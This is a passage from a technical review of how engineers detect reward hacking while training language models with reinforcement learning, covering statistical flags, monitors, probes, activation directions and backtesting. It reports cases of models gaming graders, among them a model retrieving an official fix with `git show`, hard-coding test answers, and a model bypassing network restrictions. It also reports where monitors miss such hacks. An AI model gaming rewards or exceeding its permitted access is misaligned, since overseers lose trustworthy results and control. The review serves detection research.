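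The calculation also assumes that the engineer knows the old pass rate. If the only record is 6 passes in 16 rollouts, an exact test comparing the two groups gives a probability of about 1 in 8,000, which isn't significant after the correction. With 26 passes in 64 earlier rollouts, the probability is about 6 in a million, which is significant. Collecting 64 rollouts on each of 5,000 tasks takes as much sampling as 312 training steps. Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 rollouts from the starting policy for each of 992 problems.

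A less strict correction can make up for a short record. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of flags that are false, and its threshold for flagging a task loosens as more tasks show strong results. If at least 13 of the 5,000 tasks reach the 1-in-8,000 level, the procedure flags them all and keeps the expected share of false flags at or below 5%. This works well when a flag only leads someone to read outputs, because a few unnecessary readings do little harm.

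### Telling a hack from a skill

A flag shows that the pass rate on a task has changed, but not why. A rise from 0.40 to 1.00 could come from a hack, a broken grader, or a policy that has learned to solve the problem. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a framework for training coding agents, reports environment failures that made the reward independent of what the agent did.

Flags are still useful because they narrow the search. Suppose that in one pass through the data, the policy learns to solve 300 tasks honestly and to hack another 100, and the test flags all 400. If an engineer reads one rollout from each of 20 flagged tasks, about five will be hacks. Twenty rollouts drawn at random from the whole run would contain no hacks about two-thirds of the time.

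The most direct second check is to run hidden tests that the training reward doesn't use. If the 16 passing rollouts also pass the hidden tests, the policy has probably learned the task. If they fail, it has probably found a weakness in the visible tests. But this check doesn't catch a policy that copies a correct answer, because the copied code passes the hidden tests too. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to repair a bug in Django, a web framework, but instead used the command `git show` to find the official fix in the repository's history and applied it.

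For such tasks, the engineer can remove the history and run the same checkpoint again. If the pass rate falls back towards 0.40, the policy was relying on the leak. If it stays at 1.00, the policy may have learned to solve the problem or memorised the answer during training, so a similar unseen task is a better test.

A language model that reads transcripts can check a wider range of tasks, though it will miss some hacks. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) set each monitor's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 2% of honest passes. On one coding benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could not see the policy's reasoning, caught 86% of the hacks by one model but only 61% of those by models trained to have a particular character.

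Even the lower rate could be enough to classify a task. On average, the monitor would flag 0.3 of 16 honest rollouts and nearly 10 of 16 hacks. Requiring at least three flags would misclassify an honest task about 0.4% of the time and almost never miss a hacked one. This assumes the monitor's errors are independent, which is optimistic because rollouts on one task often share an exploit, and a monitor that misses it once may miss it every time.

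A monitor's accuracy may also vary between groups of tasks. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that agreed exactly with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories. Someone should therefore label a few outputs from each flagged group by hand.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants loopholes in environments so that a program, rather than a judge, can determine whether an agent used them. The results are reliable for the planted loopholes but don't cover any others.

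### Grouping tasks that share a flaw

Many runs visit each task only a few times. Deng and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter runs on the `run_tests()` loophole averaged 193 steps, with 16 problems in a typical step, so each of the 992 problems came up about three times. In a larger run, a task may come up only once, leaving no earlier result to compare with unless someone sampled the starting policy on that task.

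Grouping tasks by grader solves much of this problem, because tasks with the same grader tend to have the same flaw. Suppose the 100 exploited tasks in the earlier example share a grader. In 25 steps, training samples about 32 of them, or 512 rollouts. Even if pass rates vary widely between tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference in average pass rate between two 25-step windows has a standard error of about 0.08. A rise from 0.40 to 1.00 is more than seven times that, so it is detectable even if no task appears twice. A rise of 0.15 would be less than two standard errors, which is hard to detect unless the engineer also has starting pass rates and can correct for the difficulty of the tasks in each window.

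Grouping tasks by grader does not always work, because two tasks can use the same kind of grader while only one of them leaks the answer. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that developers usually build repair tasks by copying a full repository and resetting it to the state before a fix. If they process the copy incorrectly, it keeps the later history, and the agent can recover the answer from it. The log should therefore also record how each task was built.

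Other task properties are also worth recording, because hack rates in evaluations vary with them. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Judges classified 57.1% of solutions as hacks overall, but the rate was 82.5% for tasks in which the same entities appeared in the training and test data, and 16.3% for a task with no real pattern to learn. *EvilGenie* (2025) found hacking far more common on 9 ambiguous programming problems than on 145 unambiguous ones. A policy that hacked every ambiguous problem in that set and no others would have an overall hack rate of only 6%.

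A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Before training, measure the starting policy's pass rate on as many tasks as compute allows, with priority for tasks whose graders are new.
2. For every rollout, log the task, environment, grader type and build method along with each component of the reward, the length and the KL.
3. For each group, plot the tail of each metric as well as its mean. One simple measure is the share of rollouts below the starting policy's 1st percentile or above its 99th. For pass rates, count the tasks that have gone from mixed results to all passes.
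4. Correct for the number of tasks, groups, metrics and steps tested. With 40 groups, one metric and 400 steps, a limit of three standard deviations would raise about 22 false alarms even if nothing changed. A limit of about 4.5 would keep the chance of any false alarm near 5%, if the noise is normally distributed.
5. Read outputs from the flagged groups and apply a second check. Read a few from unflagged groups too, because an exploit that the starting policy already used may never produce a change.

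For very rare behaviour, a quick screen can select outputs for closer review. When Anthropic searched for cases in which its models had reached the internet without permission, it first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as web addresses. The scan selected 9.2 million, or 1.9%, for review by Claude. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or greater severity. A screen like this can find only hacks that leave the traces it checks for.

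### Reported cases

Anthropic found one of the smallest reported hacks while training Claude Mythos Preview. According to the model's system card, the policy occasionally got around network restrictions and downloaded data that let it shortcut the task. It attempted this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. With a pass/fail reward, successes at that rate could raise the mean reward by at most 0.0001. Researchers found the behaviour by having Claude Opus 4.6 summarise several hundred thousand transcripts and rate each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would probably have contained no successful attempt.

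Flawed environments can make up a much larger share. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix during a freeze in spring 2026. That figure also counts broken tasks and misconfiguration, so the share with reward hacks was smaller. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

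In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained cooperating agents across 147 environments. The reward hacks they describe include leaked reference answers and solutions that agents could recover from the environment. A policy could use flaws like these to cheat, but it may not exploit them every time. Developers can look for such flaws before training starts. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an agent that searched each environment for exploits. The developers fixed what it found and reran it until it could find no more, then kept auditing during training.

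In the best-documented case of a problem that occurred while metrics looked healthy, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which gave higher scores to answers with such words. Responses with that personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest. No failing evaluation or spike in a training metric exposed the habit. OpenAI found the cause by comparing outputs for the same task with and without the words. The Nerdy reward favoured the outputs with them in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. The example is mild, but a reward that applied to a small part of training had clearly taught the models something its designers did not intend.

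### Prompts that spread a hack

A hack on a few tasks matters more if training spreads it to others. Deng and colleagues used SimHack, their simulator of hacking during training, to estimate how strongly reinforcing a hack on one prompt raises the hack rate on the rest, in the environment where policies could hard-code the examples shown in the prompt. The prompt with the highest estimate asked for the number of ways to colour a grid. In the rollout they show, the code returns the right answers for three grid sizes and zero for everything else.

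Such blatant hard-coding was rare at first. Among rollouts that passed only the visible examples, ordinary wrong solutions were far more common, but hard-coding eventually dominated training. Ranking prompts by their current hack rate could therefore miss the ones that matter most. However, Deng and colleagues' ranking comes from a fitted model, and they don't report a training run that leaves out the top prompts. Until someone runs that test, a high rank is a good reason to inspect a prompt's grader but weak evidence that removing the prompt would prevent the hack.

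In real runs, learned behaviour has moved between groups of tasks. In February 2026, Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, including on tasks that had never mentioned one. Anthropic traced the notes to environments whose prompts mentioned a reviewer. The model was also adding disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour and discarded three days of training. At OpenAI, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it.

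Hacks can also spread from one kind of task to another. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), policies that learned to cheat on a number puzzle also cheated on two programming benchmarks, though less often on the harder one. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that training a policy to game code tests raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. Detectors transferred less well, with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.62 between code gaming and the other hacks studied, not far above chance. A detector built for the original hack may therefore miss the form it takes on other tasks.

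These experiments trained policies to hack on purpose, so they are weaker evidence about a flaw that affects only 2% of tasks. The same applies to *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, in which Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments, all known to be hackable. The model later attacked outside systems in simulated security tests, but it looked aligned in evaluations without a clear grader. An engineer checking whether a hack has spread should therefore include tasks with a visible grader, because ordinary behavioural tests may miss it.

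A local hack could give early warning of a general one even if both grow at the same rate, because the increase becomes measurable in the affected group long before anyone could see it elsewhere. In OpenAI's figures, mentions of goblins were 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in other responses, so if a sample of Nerdy responses contained 78 mentions, an equally large sample of other responses would contain about one. None of these studies measures how many training steps pass between a local hack and a general one, and some local hacks may never spread. Once engineers confirm a hack in one group, they can count attempts at the same exploit in the other groups, including attempts that fail and earn no reward.

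## Testing checkpoints directly when training metrics show nothing

Training metrics depend on the rollouts sampled during training. If a policy would use an exploit once in a million attempts, or could describe it but hasn't yet tried it, those rollouts contain nothing to measure. An engineer can instead test a saved checkpoint directly, for example by asking the policy about its grader, steering it towards an exploit, or changing its answers and scoring them again. These tests use extra compute, and most need at least a guess about what the exploit will look like.

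### Asking the policy about its grader

Beigi and colleagues looked for a skill that a policy might learn before it starts to hack. They call it PRIME, for Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation, and divide it into three components:

- **Correctness self-assessment:** the policy can judge whether a solution does the intended task.
- **Proxy recognition:** the policy can predict what a limited set of tests would accept, and what those tests would miss.
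- **Exploit reasoning:** the policy can identify a specific way for a wrong solution to pass.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on competitive programming problems. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test harness with three known loopholes. One loophole is that the harness accepts an object that evaluates as equal to anything it is compared with. A complete harness, which training did not use, measured true performance.

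At each checkpoint, the policy received a fixed set of problems, each with a solution that passes the flawed tests and fails the complete ones. It answered one question for each of the three components of the PRIME score, without seeing any test results. Two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked each reply from 0 to 5. For exploit reasoning, a 4 requires a specific mechanism and a 5 requires enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. The PRIME score is the share of examples on which the policy gets at least 4 for all three components. Human checkers agreed with the judges on 92% of the labels they audited.

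The share of solutions that passed the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while the share that passed the flawed tests rose to 0.86. The table shows how early each signal appeared relative to the onset of sustained hacking and to the peak in the complete-test pass rate.

| Signal | Step | Lead over sustained hacking (step 164) | Lead over the peak of true performance (step 100) |
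|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness self-assessment reaches 0.25 | 27 | 137 | 73 |
| Proxy recognition reaches 0.25 | 47 | 117 | 53 |
| Exploit reasoning reaches 0.25 | 103 | 61 | −3 |
| PRIME score reaches 0.35 | 124 | 40 | −24 |

Correctness self-assessment and proxy recognition rose well before any damage, but neither is specific to hacking. A policy that is getting better at programming should also get better at spotting wrong solutions and predicting test results. Exploit reasoning, the component most specific to hacking, crossed its threshold just after true performance peaked.

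Beigi and colleagues also tested whether the PRIME score helps predict later hacking beyond what the current hack rate already shows. They sorted 200 checkpoints from before the onset by both measures and looked up the hack rate 20 steps later.

| PRIME score now | Hack rate now below 5% | Hack rate now 5–15% | Hack rate now 15–30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Middle | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
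| High | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

The top right and bottom left cells are the strongest evidence for the method. Checkpoints that rarely hacked but had a high PRIME score had a hack rate of 0.37 twenty steps later, while those that already hacked 15–30% of the time but had a low score reached only 0.25. An engineer who looked only at the current hack rate would have expected the second group to hack more.

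However, the comparison doesn't control for time. The PRIME score rises during training, so the high-scoring checkpoints in each column are probably later ones, closer to a hack that would have begun near step 164 anyway. The step number might predict the hack rate almost as well as the score does. Checkpoints from the same run also resemble one another, so 200 of them provide less evidence than 200 separate runs would. A fairer test would match checkpoints by step number across runs that start hacking at different times.

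The PRIME score also stays high after someone fixes the reward. At about step 180, Beigi and colleagues replaced the flawed tests with the complete ones in a copy of the run. The hack rate fell from 0.40 to 0.06 within 20 steps and later to 0.03, but the score stayed near 0.73, so it would have falsely signaled current hacking for the rest of that run. The score did reflect something real, though, because when they restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

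Scores from different models aren't directly comparable either. In a comparison of model families, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ended training with the highest score, 0.82, but a hack rate of only 0.48. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had a lower score, 0.78, but a higher hack rate, 0.65. An engineer would therefore need a separate threshold for each model. Beigi and colleagues don't give a false alarm rate for runs that never hack.

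A more basic limit of the test is that someone has to supply the hacked solutions. The policy only has to explain why a given exploit works, which is easier than inventing one, so the score measures readiness to understand known exploits. The score might also rise for exploits that nobody has thought of, but a fixed set of examples can't show that.

### Reading activations instead of answers

A policy may recognise an exploit without mentioning it. In the same experiments, about a third of the exploit recognition that direct questions revealed did not appear in the policy's written reasoning during training. Beigi and colleagues therefore also looked at the policy's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text.

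For each component, they averaged the policy's activations over examples where it had scored 4 or 5, and separately over examples where it had scored 0 or 1. Subtracting one average from the other gave a direction associated with that component. Measuring a checkpoint's activations along this direction gives a score before the policy has written any of its answer.

By this measure, the three components appeared at about steps 22, 43 and 96, between four and seven steps earlier than in the policy's answers. Exploit reasoning now came just before the peak of true performance. But the researchers computed the directions from a checkpoint at step 200, after sustained hacking had begun, and applied them to earlier checkpoints, so an engineer at step 96 of a new run would not have had them. The directions transferred fairly well to exploits left out when computing them, with AUROCs between 0.81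 and 0.86. Directions from an earlier run of the same model might work too, but nobody has shown that they give the same lead in a new run.

The directions seem to contribute to hacking. Removing all three from the activations lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points and barely changed programming accuracy on a test without the flawed evaluator. Removing them also increased ordinary failures, so Beigi and colleagues don't recommend it as a fix.

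*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* uses a related method that scores every token of a response. It trains sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once, then fits simple classifiers to those features. The paper reports that signs of hacking often emerge early in a response, so a monitor like this could stop a bad answer before the policy finishes writing it. But the models it studied had already learned to hack during fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether the monitor could warn of a hack that training hasn't yet produced.

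### Misalignment tests

Reward hacking on coding tasks can lead to bad behaviour elsewhere, so an engineer might hope to get the first warning from general tests of misalignment. In one such test, the model answers open-ended questions unrelated to programming, and the engineer counts the harmful answers.

The available evidence suggests that misalignment scores rise at the same time as reward hacking or slightly after it, which is too late for an early warning. In the runs by Beigi and colleagues, the rate of misaligned answers began to rise about 45 steps after the PRIME score crossed its threshold at step 124, or at about step 169. Sustained hacking had begun at step 164. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, trained models on coding environments that Anthropic had used in production and found that misalignment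 scores rose sharply when the models learned to hack. Misalignment tests are still useful for measuring how far the misalignment has spread, and a rise in scores is a good reason to search the training environments for a hack that other checks have missed.

### Estimating exploits too rare to sample

If a policy used an exploit in one of every two million rollouts, an engineer could sample 10,000 rollouts at every checkpoint and see no exploits, even if the rate were doubling every few steps. In 2026, EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, tried to measure such rates with importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events.

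The method starts the policy's reasoning with text that makes an exploit more likely, and then corrects for how unlikely the policy was to write that text itself. For one problem,

estimated exploit rate = (1/m) × Σ E × p(prefix) / q(prefix)

where m is the number of attempts, E is 1 if the attempt ends in an exploit and 0 if not, p is the probability that the policy would write the prefix, and q is the probability that the source of prefixes would write it.

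Suppose the policy writes a certain prefix once in a million rollouts, and half of the rollouts with that prefix end in an exploit. The true exploit rate is then one in two million. If the source writes the prefix once in 100 attempts, an exploit occurs about once in 200 attempts. Each exploit is weighted by 0.000001 / 0.01, or 0.0001, so the estimated rate is 0.0001 / 200, or one in two million, which matches the true rate.

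The estimate is usually too low if the source rarely writes the prefixes that account for most of the policy's exploits. Suppose a different prefix also leads to exploits half the time, and the policy writes it once in 1,000 rollouts, but the source writes it only once in a million. The true rate is about one in 2,000. A sample of 10,000 attempts from the source has only a 1% chance of including that prefix, so the estimate will usually still be near one in two million, about 1,000 times too low.

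Good prefixes therefore have to lead to exploits and resemble text the policy would write. EleutherAI made them with what it calls reasoning interpolation. It fine-tuned a copy of the model to write exploits without reasoning first, then let the copy reason before answering and used the opening words of that reasoning as prefixes. Because the fine-tuning did not train the reasoning directly, the copy's reasoning should still resemble the original model's.

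The experiment used GPT-OSS-20b and coding problems with many types of exploit, each with a hint about the flaw. EleutherAI compared the estimates with rates measured by ordinary sampling. It separately examined four exploit types that ordinary sampling did not find until checkpoint 25.

| Checkpoint | All types, estimated | All types, measured | Four late types, estimated | Four late types, measured |
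|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00029 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹² | 0 |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0030 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0045 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 | 0.00081 | 0.00099 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.0075 | 0.040 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.33 |

Up to checkpoint 15, the estimates for all types were two to five orders of magnitude too low. They were also erratic, falling by a factor of 1,000 between checkpoints 6 and 15 while the measured rate rose. The estimate at checkpoint 76 is above 1, which is impossible for a probability and comes from a few samples with very large weights. These estimates are too unreliable for an engineer to conclude that hacking is unlikely and leave a run unmonitored.

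EleutherAI had more success with the trend. It fitted a line to each exploit type's estimates over the first few checkpoints and used the slope to predict whether the model would ever use that type in more than 10% of attempts. The AUROC was 0.90 with checkpoints up to about step 5 and 1.00 with checkpoints up to about step 14. Prefixes from an unrelated model gave 0.63 and 0.82, and prefixes written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 0.27 and 0.52. The measured rate across all types passed 10% between checkpoints 44 and 76, so a correct prediction at step 14 came at least 30 steps before that.

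The perfect AUC at step 14 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test had only 16 cases. Six exploit types passed the 10% mark and ten did not, which gives 60 pairs to rank. Eight of the ten negatives came from models that had never trained on exploits, so 48 pairs only test whether the method can tell a model trained on exploits from one that wasn't. The other 12 compare exploit types within the same model, which is closer to what an engineer needs to know. The AUC of 0.90 at step 5 means the method ranked six pairs in the wrong order. If all six were among those 12, it did no better than chance at comparing exploit types within a model. At step 14 it ranked all 12 correctly, but they involve only two negative cases. EleutherAI acknowledges that the task was probably too easy and that two such cases can't support a firm conclusion.

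The models also learned by supervised fine-tuning on examples of exploits, not by reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning raises the exploit rate steadily from the first step. In reinforcement learning, the rate could stay flat for hundreds of steps, until the policy happens to sample an exploit, and then rise quickly, so a slope measured while the rate is flat might not predict the rise.

The experiment's most useful finding may be that early exploits looked accidental, the result of ordinary reasoning that happened to produce code the checker wrongly accepted. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the 56 exploits found by ordinary sampling had no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in the reasoning. By checkpoint 44, that share had dropped to 16.7% of 192 exploits. Beigi and colleagues found a similar shift when they showed the policy hacked solutions. Its reasoning treated 82% of them as correct at step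 40, but identified 74% as wrong by step 200. Methods that look for deliberate cheating will therefore tend to miss the first hacks, which are the ones that training reinforces.

### Changing the answer and scoring it again

A hack often depends on a feature of the answer that shouldn't affect its score. Akter and colleagues test for this by changing one thing at a time. They make five versions of an answer that change the format but keep the meaning, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers. They make another five that keep the format but change the content, by paraphrasing or extracting the key information. The judge then scores all of them.

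Let F be the original score minus the average score of the reformatted versions, and C the original score minus the average score of the versions with changed content. The test statistic is

G = F / (F + C)

with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. If G is above 0.6, the test flags the answer as gaming the judge. In one of the paper's examples, a clear and honest summary has F = 0.08 and C = 0.15, so G is 0.35 and the test doesn't flag it.

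The formula can fail when changing the content raises the score, which makes C negative. Akter and colleagues describe G as a number between 0 and 1, but their own example of a gamed answer has F = 0.31 and C = −0.12, which gives G = 1.63. The test still flags that answer, but with F = 0.10 and the same C, G would be −5 and the test would miss an answer whose score depends on format alone. Anyone using the test should look at F and C separately.

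The complete system combines this stress test with two other detectors, one that tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings and one that checks for correct answers with invalid reasoning. Akter and colleagues compared the full system with simpler methods on 1,200 answers that people had labelled.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Length only | 0.534 |
| Probes | 0.651 |
| KL | 0.652 |
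| Disagreement among reward models | 0.687 |
| Combined system without the stress test | 0.694 |
| Combined system | 0.734 |

The stress test adds a modest 0.04 to the F1 score that the other two detectors achieve, and the combined system beats disagreement among reward models by about the same amount. F1 scores measure how well each method separates gamed answers from honest ones, not how early it detects gaming.

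Akter and colleagues trained Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and saved ten checkpoints per run. They report that the first alarm came a median of three checkpoints before people preferred the trained model's answers less than half the time. That is a late reference point, because a policy can game its judge for a long time before people start to prefer the alternative answers.

The alarms the paper describes in detail came from the correlation detector, at checkpoint 4 with GPT-4 as the judge and checkpoint 3 with Llama-3-70B. But the paper's monitoring protocol reserves checkpoints 1 to 5 for calibration and raises no alarms until checkpoint 6. If quality fell three checkpoints after those alarms, at about checkpoints 7 and 6, a system that followed the protocol would have given one checkpoint of warning with GPT-4 and none with Llama-3-70B. The detector also needs fresh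 human ratings to compute the correlation, and an engineer who has those at every checkpoint can measure true performance directly.

The reported false positive rate of 6.2% applies to single answers. During training, the system intervenes when it flags more than 10% of the answers at a checkpoint. If clean runs had the same false positive rate and the engineer tested 100 independent answers at each of ten checkpoints, the system would intervene at least once in about 37% of those runs.

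The stress test also misses hacks that survive reformatting. Alone, it caught only 14% of confident false claims, 12% of sycophantic answers and 18% of invented citations. The combined system caught 71% to 75% of these, mostly through the correlation with human ratings. The stress test is useful when an engineer suspects that a judge gives higher scores to answers with bullet points, because it can show which feature of the format the policy is exploiting.

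### An agent that reads the training log

Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent the more open-ended task of reading the log of a finished CHERRL run and working out when hacking began. The agent could see the prompts, outputs, training steps, grading criteria and overall reward, but not the clean score or the planted bias. It compared early outputs with late ones, formed a hypothesis about the shortcut, measured how common the shortcut was, and then searched the steps in between for the point where its use began to rise sharply.

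They compared its estimates with the reference onsets from CHERRL's joint rule. As a baseline, a fixed monitor read the policy's reasoning in three rollouts at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

| Run | Reference onset | Agent's estimate | Fixed monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 75 (7 late) | None |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 | 86 (5 early) | None |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 | 132 (16 late) | 169 (53 late) |
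| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 383 (82 late) | 283 (18 early) |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 454 (6 early) | None |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 482 (4 late) | 332 (146 early) |

The agent's onset estimate was late in four runs and early in two. The largest error was in the format run, but that estimate still fell within the run's wide onset interval. The fixed monitor missed half of the hacks, and giving it the reward as well did not help.

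Although the agent was five or six steps early, it would not have given an engineer that much warning, because it worked backwards from the whole log, including later steps where the shortcut was everywhere. At step 86 of the lexical run, an engineer would have had no later outputs for the agent to compare. Running the agent every 25 steps on the log so far would be affordable, at about $0.05 per analysis with the model that Wang and colleagues used. But it could find a shortcut only once some outputs contained it, so its signal would at best coincide with the shortcut's appearance.

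All six runs in this comparison involved reward hacking, so the results don't include a false alarm rate. An agent asked to find a shortcut may well find one in any long run, because training without hacking also changes a policy's style. The agent can finish without raising an alarm if no hypothesis holds up, and the two CHERRL settings where hacking never took off would be a good test of whether it does.

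For now, the agent is better suited to investigation. It can work out afterwards when a hack began, which helps in choosing a checkpoint to return to, and researchers can turn its description of the shortcut into a simple text search for the next run.

### Shortcuts that accompany good answers

The CHERRL runs also contain a signal that came before every onset. Wang and colleagues looked at the first 60 steps of each run, before hacking had begun in any of them, and asked whether the planted feature tended to appear in good answers or bad ones. They measured this with an odds ratio:

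odds ratio = [a / (1 − a)] / [b / (1 − b)]

where a is the share of good answers that contain the feature, b is the share of other answers that contain it, and a good answer is one with a clean score above 0.5. If 20% of good answers and 10% of the others contain a phrase, the odds ratio is 0.25 / 0.11, or 2.25. A value of 1 means no association, and a value below 1 means that the feature is more common in bad answers.

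| Run | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Reference onset |
|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, lexical | 1.09 | 116 |
| HealthBench, tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Runs with higher odds ratios started hacking earlier. This order holds without exception within each dataset, and the rank correlation across all six runs is −0.83. Wang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that training reinforces a feature that often appears in good answers along with whatever made those answers good, so the feature becomes common sooner. If the feature appears mostly in bad answers, ordinary learning discourages it, and the policy takes longer to learn that it earns a bonus.

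At step 60, this measure would have given 8 to 418 steps of notice. It helps predict when a hack will start, but not whether one will. The comparison covers six runs that all hacked, too few to set a threshold. The calculation also needs a list of suspected features and a trustworthy score for the answers. Wang and colleagues had both because they had planted the biases themselves.

Prompting the model before training gave a similar clue to how fast a hack spreads once it starts. When asked to produce each feature, the untrained Qwen3-4B succeeded in 95% to 100% of attempts for the lexical, tone and self-praise features but only 66% for the three-part format, which was also the only hack that spread slowly after its onset. This test takes a few hundred outputs and no training, so a team that suspects its judge of several biases could use it to estimate which would leave the least time to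 react.

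## Measuring lead time and false alarms

Wang and colleagues reported their odds ratios only for runs that went on to hack, so the measure has no known false alarm rate. Most claims of early warning also lack one. An engineer with an archive of finished runs can estimate it by backtesting the alarm, which means replaying it on those runs and recording how often it was right or wrong and how early it fired.

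### Replaying old runs

Before looking at the data, the engineer writes down the onset rule, the alarm's threshold and a window, such as 100 steps, within which a hack must follow the alarm. Choosing the onset rule afterwards can shift the lead time by 100 steps, as in the invented run used earlier. The engineer should tune the threshold only on separate runs. Akter and colleagues held out whole combinations of task, model and judge for testing, so that no test run was a near copy of a run used for tuning.

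The archive has to include runs that never hacked, both those where the loophole was closed and those where it was open but the policy never exploited it. The latter are the harder test because they resemble hacked runs in everything except the outcome. They occur naturally in the easy dataset of Wong and colleagues, where only 60% of unmonitored runs hacked.

Each recipe also needs several random seeds. Deng and colleagues trained ten runs on each of eight recipes and repeatedly split each recipe's runs into two groups of five. The median onsets of the two groups differed by 24% on average, although the runs differed only in their seeds. With one run per recipe, an engineer can't separate the effect of the recipe from the effect of the seed.

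The replay then goes through each run in order. At step 100, the alarm may use only readings from steps 1 to 100. Later data can leak in through ordinary processing:

- A smoothed curve often averages readings from both sides of a step. CHERRL's onset rule does this with two later steps, which is fine for dating a hack afterwards but not for an alarm.
- Rescaling a metric by its largest value in the run uses a number that nobody knows until the run ends. The rewards that CHERRL's detectors received had this scaling.
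- A detector built from a late checkpoint contains information from after the hack, like the activation directions that Beigi and colleagues computed at step 200.

If the alarm is a language model, the engineer should replay it several times, because its answers vary. On repeated trials of the same CHERRL runs, the fixed monitor's onset estimates had a standard deviation of about 164 steps, compared with about 8 for the best agent. A single trial could therefore make the fixed monitor look more accurate than it is.

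### Runs that ended early

A run that stopped at step 160 without hacking might have hacked at step 170. Statisticians call such a run censored, meaning we know only that the event had not happened by the time observation ended. With a 100-step window, an alarm at step 150 of that run cannot be scored as right or wrong, so the backtest should count it separately.

Censoring also affects the estimate of how many runs hack. Take ten runs, of which three hack at steps 120, 150 and 200, two stop clean at step 160, and five reach step 400 clean. Counting the stopped runs as clean gives a hack rate of 30% by step 200, and dropping them gives 37.5%. The Kaplan–Meier method, the standard correction, multiplies the chances of surviving each onset among the runs still being observed:

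1 − (9/10 × 8/9 × 5/6) = 33%

The method assumes that the reason for stopping a run was unrelated to the risk of a hack. This is often false for archived runs because engineers stop runs that look bad. If someone stopped a run because entropy collapsed, the archive can't show whether the entropy alarm was right. The remedy is to let some runs continue after an alarm and only log it. Wong and colleagues avoid much of the problem by training long enough for any hack to take over fully.

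### Scoring the alarm

Suppose the archive holds 40 runs of 400 steps each, and reward hacking occurs in 10 of them. In 8 of those 10, the alarm fires before the onset and within the window. It also fires 18 times in 12 of the 30 clean runs, counting an alarm that stays on for several steps in a row as one.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of hacked runs with an alarm in time | 8 of 10, or 80% |
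| Precision | Share of alarmed runs in which a hack followed in time | 8 of 20, or 40% |
| Clean runs with a false alarm | Share of clean runs in which the alarm fired at all | 12 of 30, or 40% |
| False alarms per clean run | False alarms divided by clean runs | 18 / 30, or 0.6 |
| False alarms per thousand clean steps | False alarms divided by clean steps, in thousands | 18 / 12, or 1.5 |

Precision and the share of clean runs with a false alarm are both 40% here by coincidence. The rate per thousand steps allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. At 1.5 false alarms per thousand steps, a clean run of 2,000 steps would have three on average, so an alarm that seems tolerable in short experiments can be unusable in a long run.

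A report of lead time should include the distribution as well as an average. In this example, suppose the eight timely alarms came 90, 75, 60, 45, 40, 30, 20 and 10 steps before the onset. Of the other two hacked runs, one had an alarm 15 steps late and one had none. Precision excludes the late alarm because it was correct but useless as a warning. The median lead of the eight successes is 42.5 steps. Over all ten hacked runs, ranking the late and missing alarms last, it is 35. An engineer who needs 25 steps to respond would have had enough time in only six of the ten runs, which the median of the successes alone would not show.

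### When few runs hack

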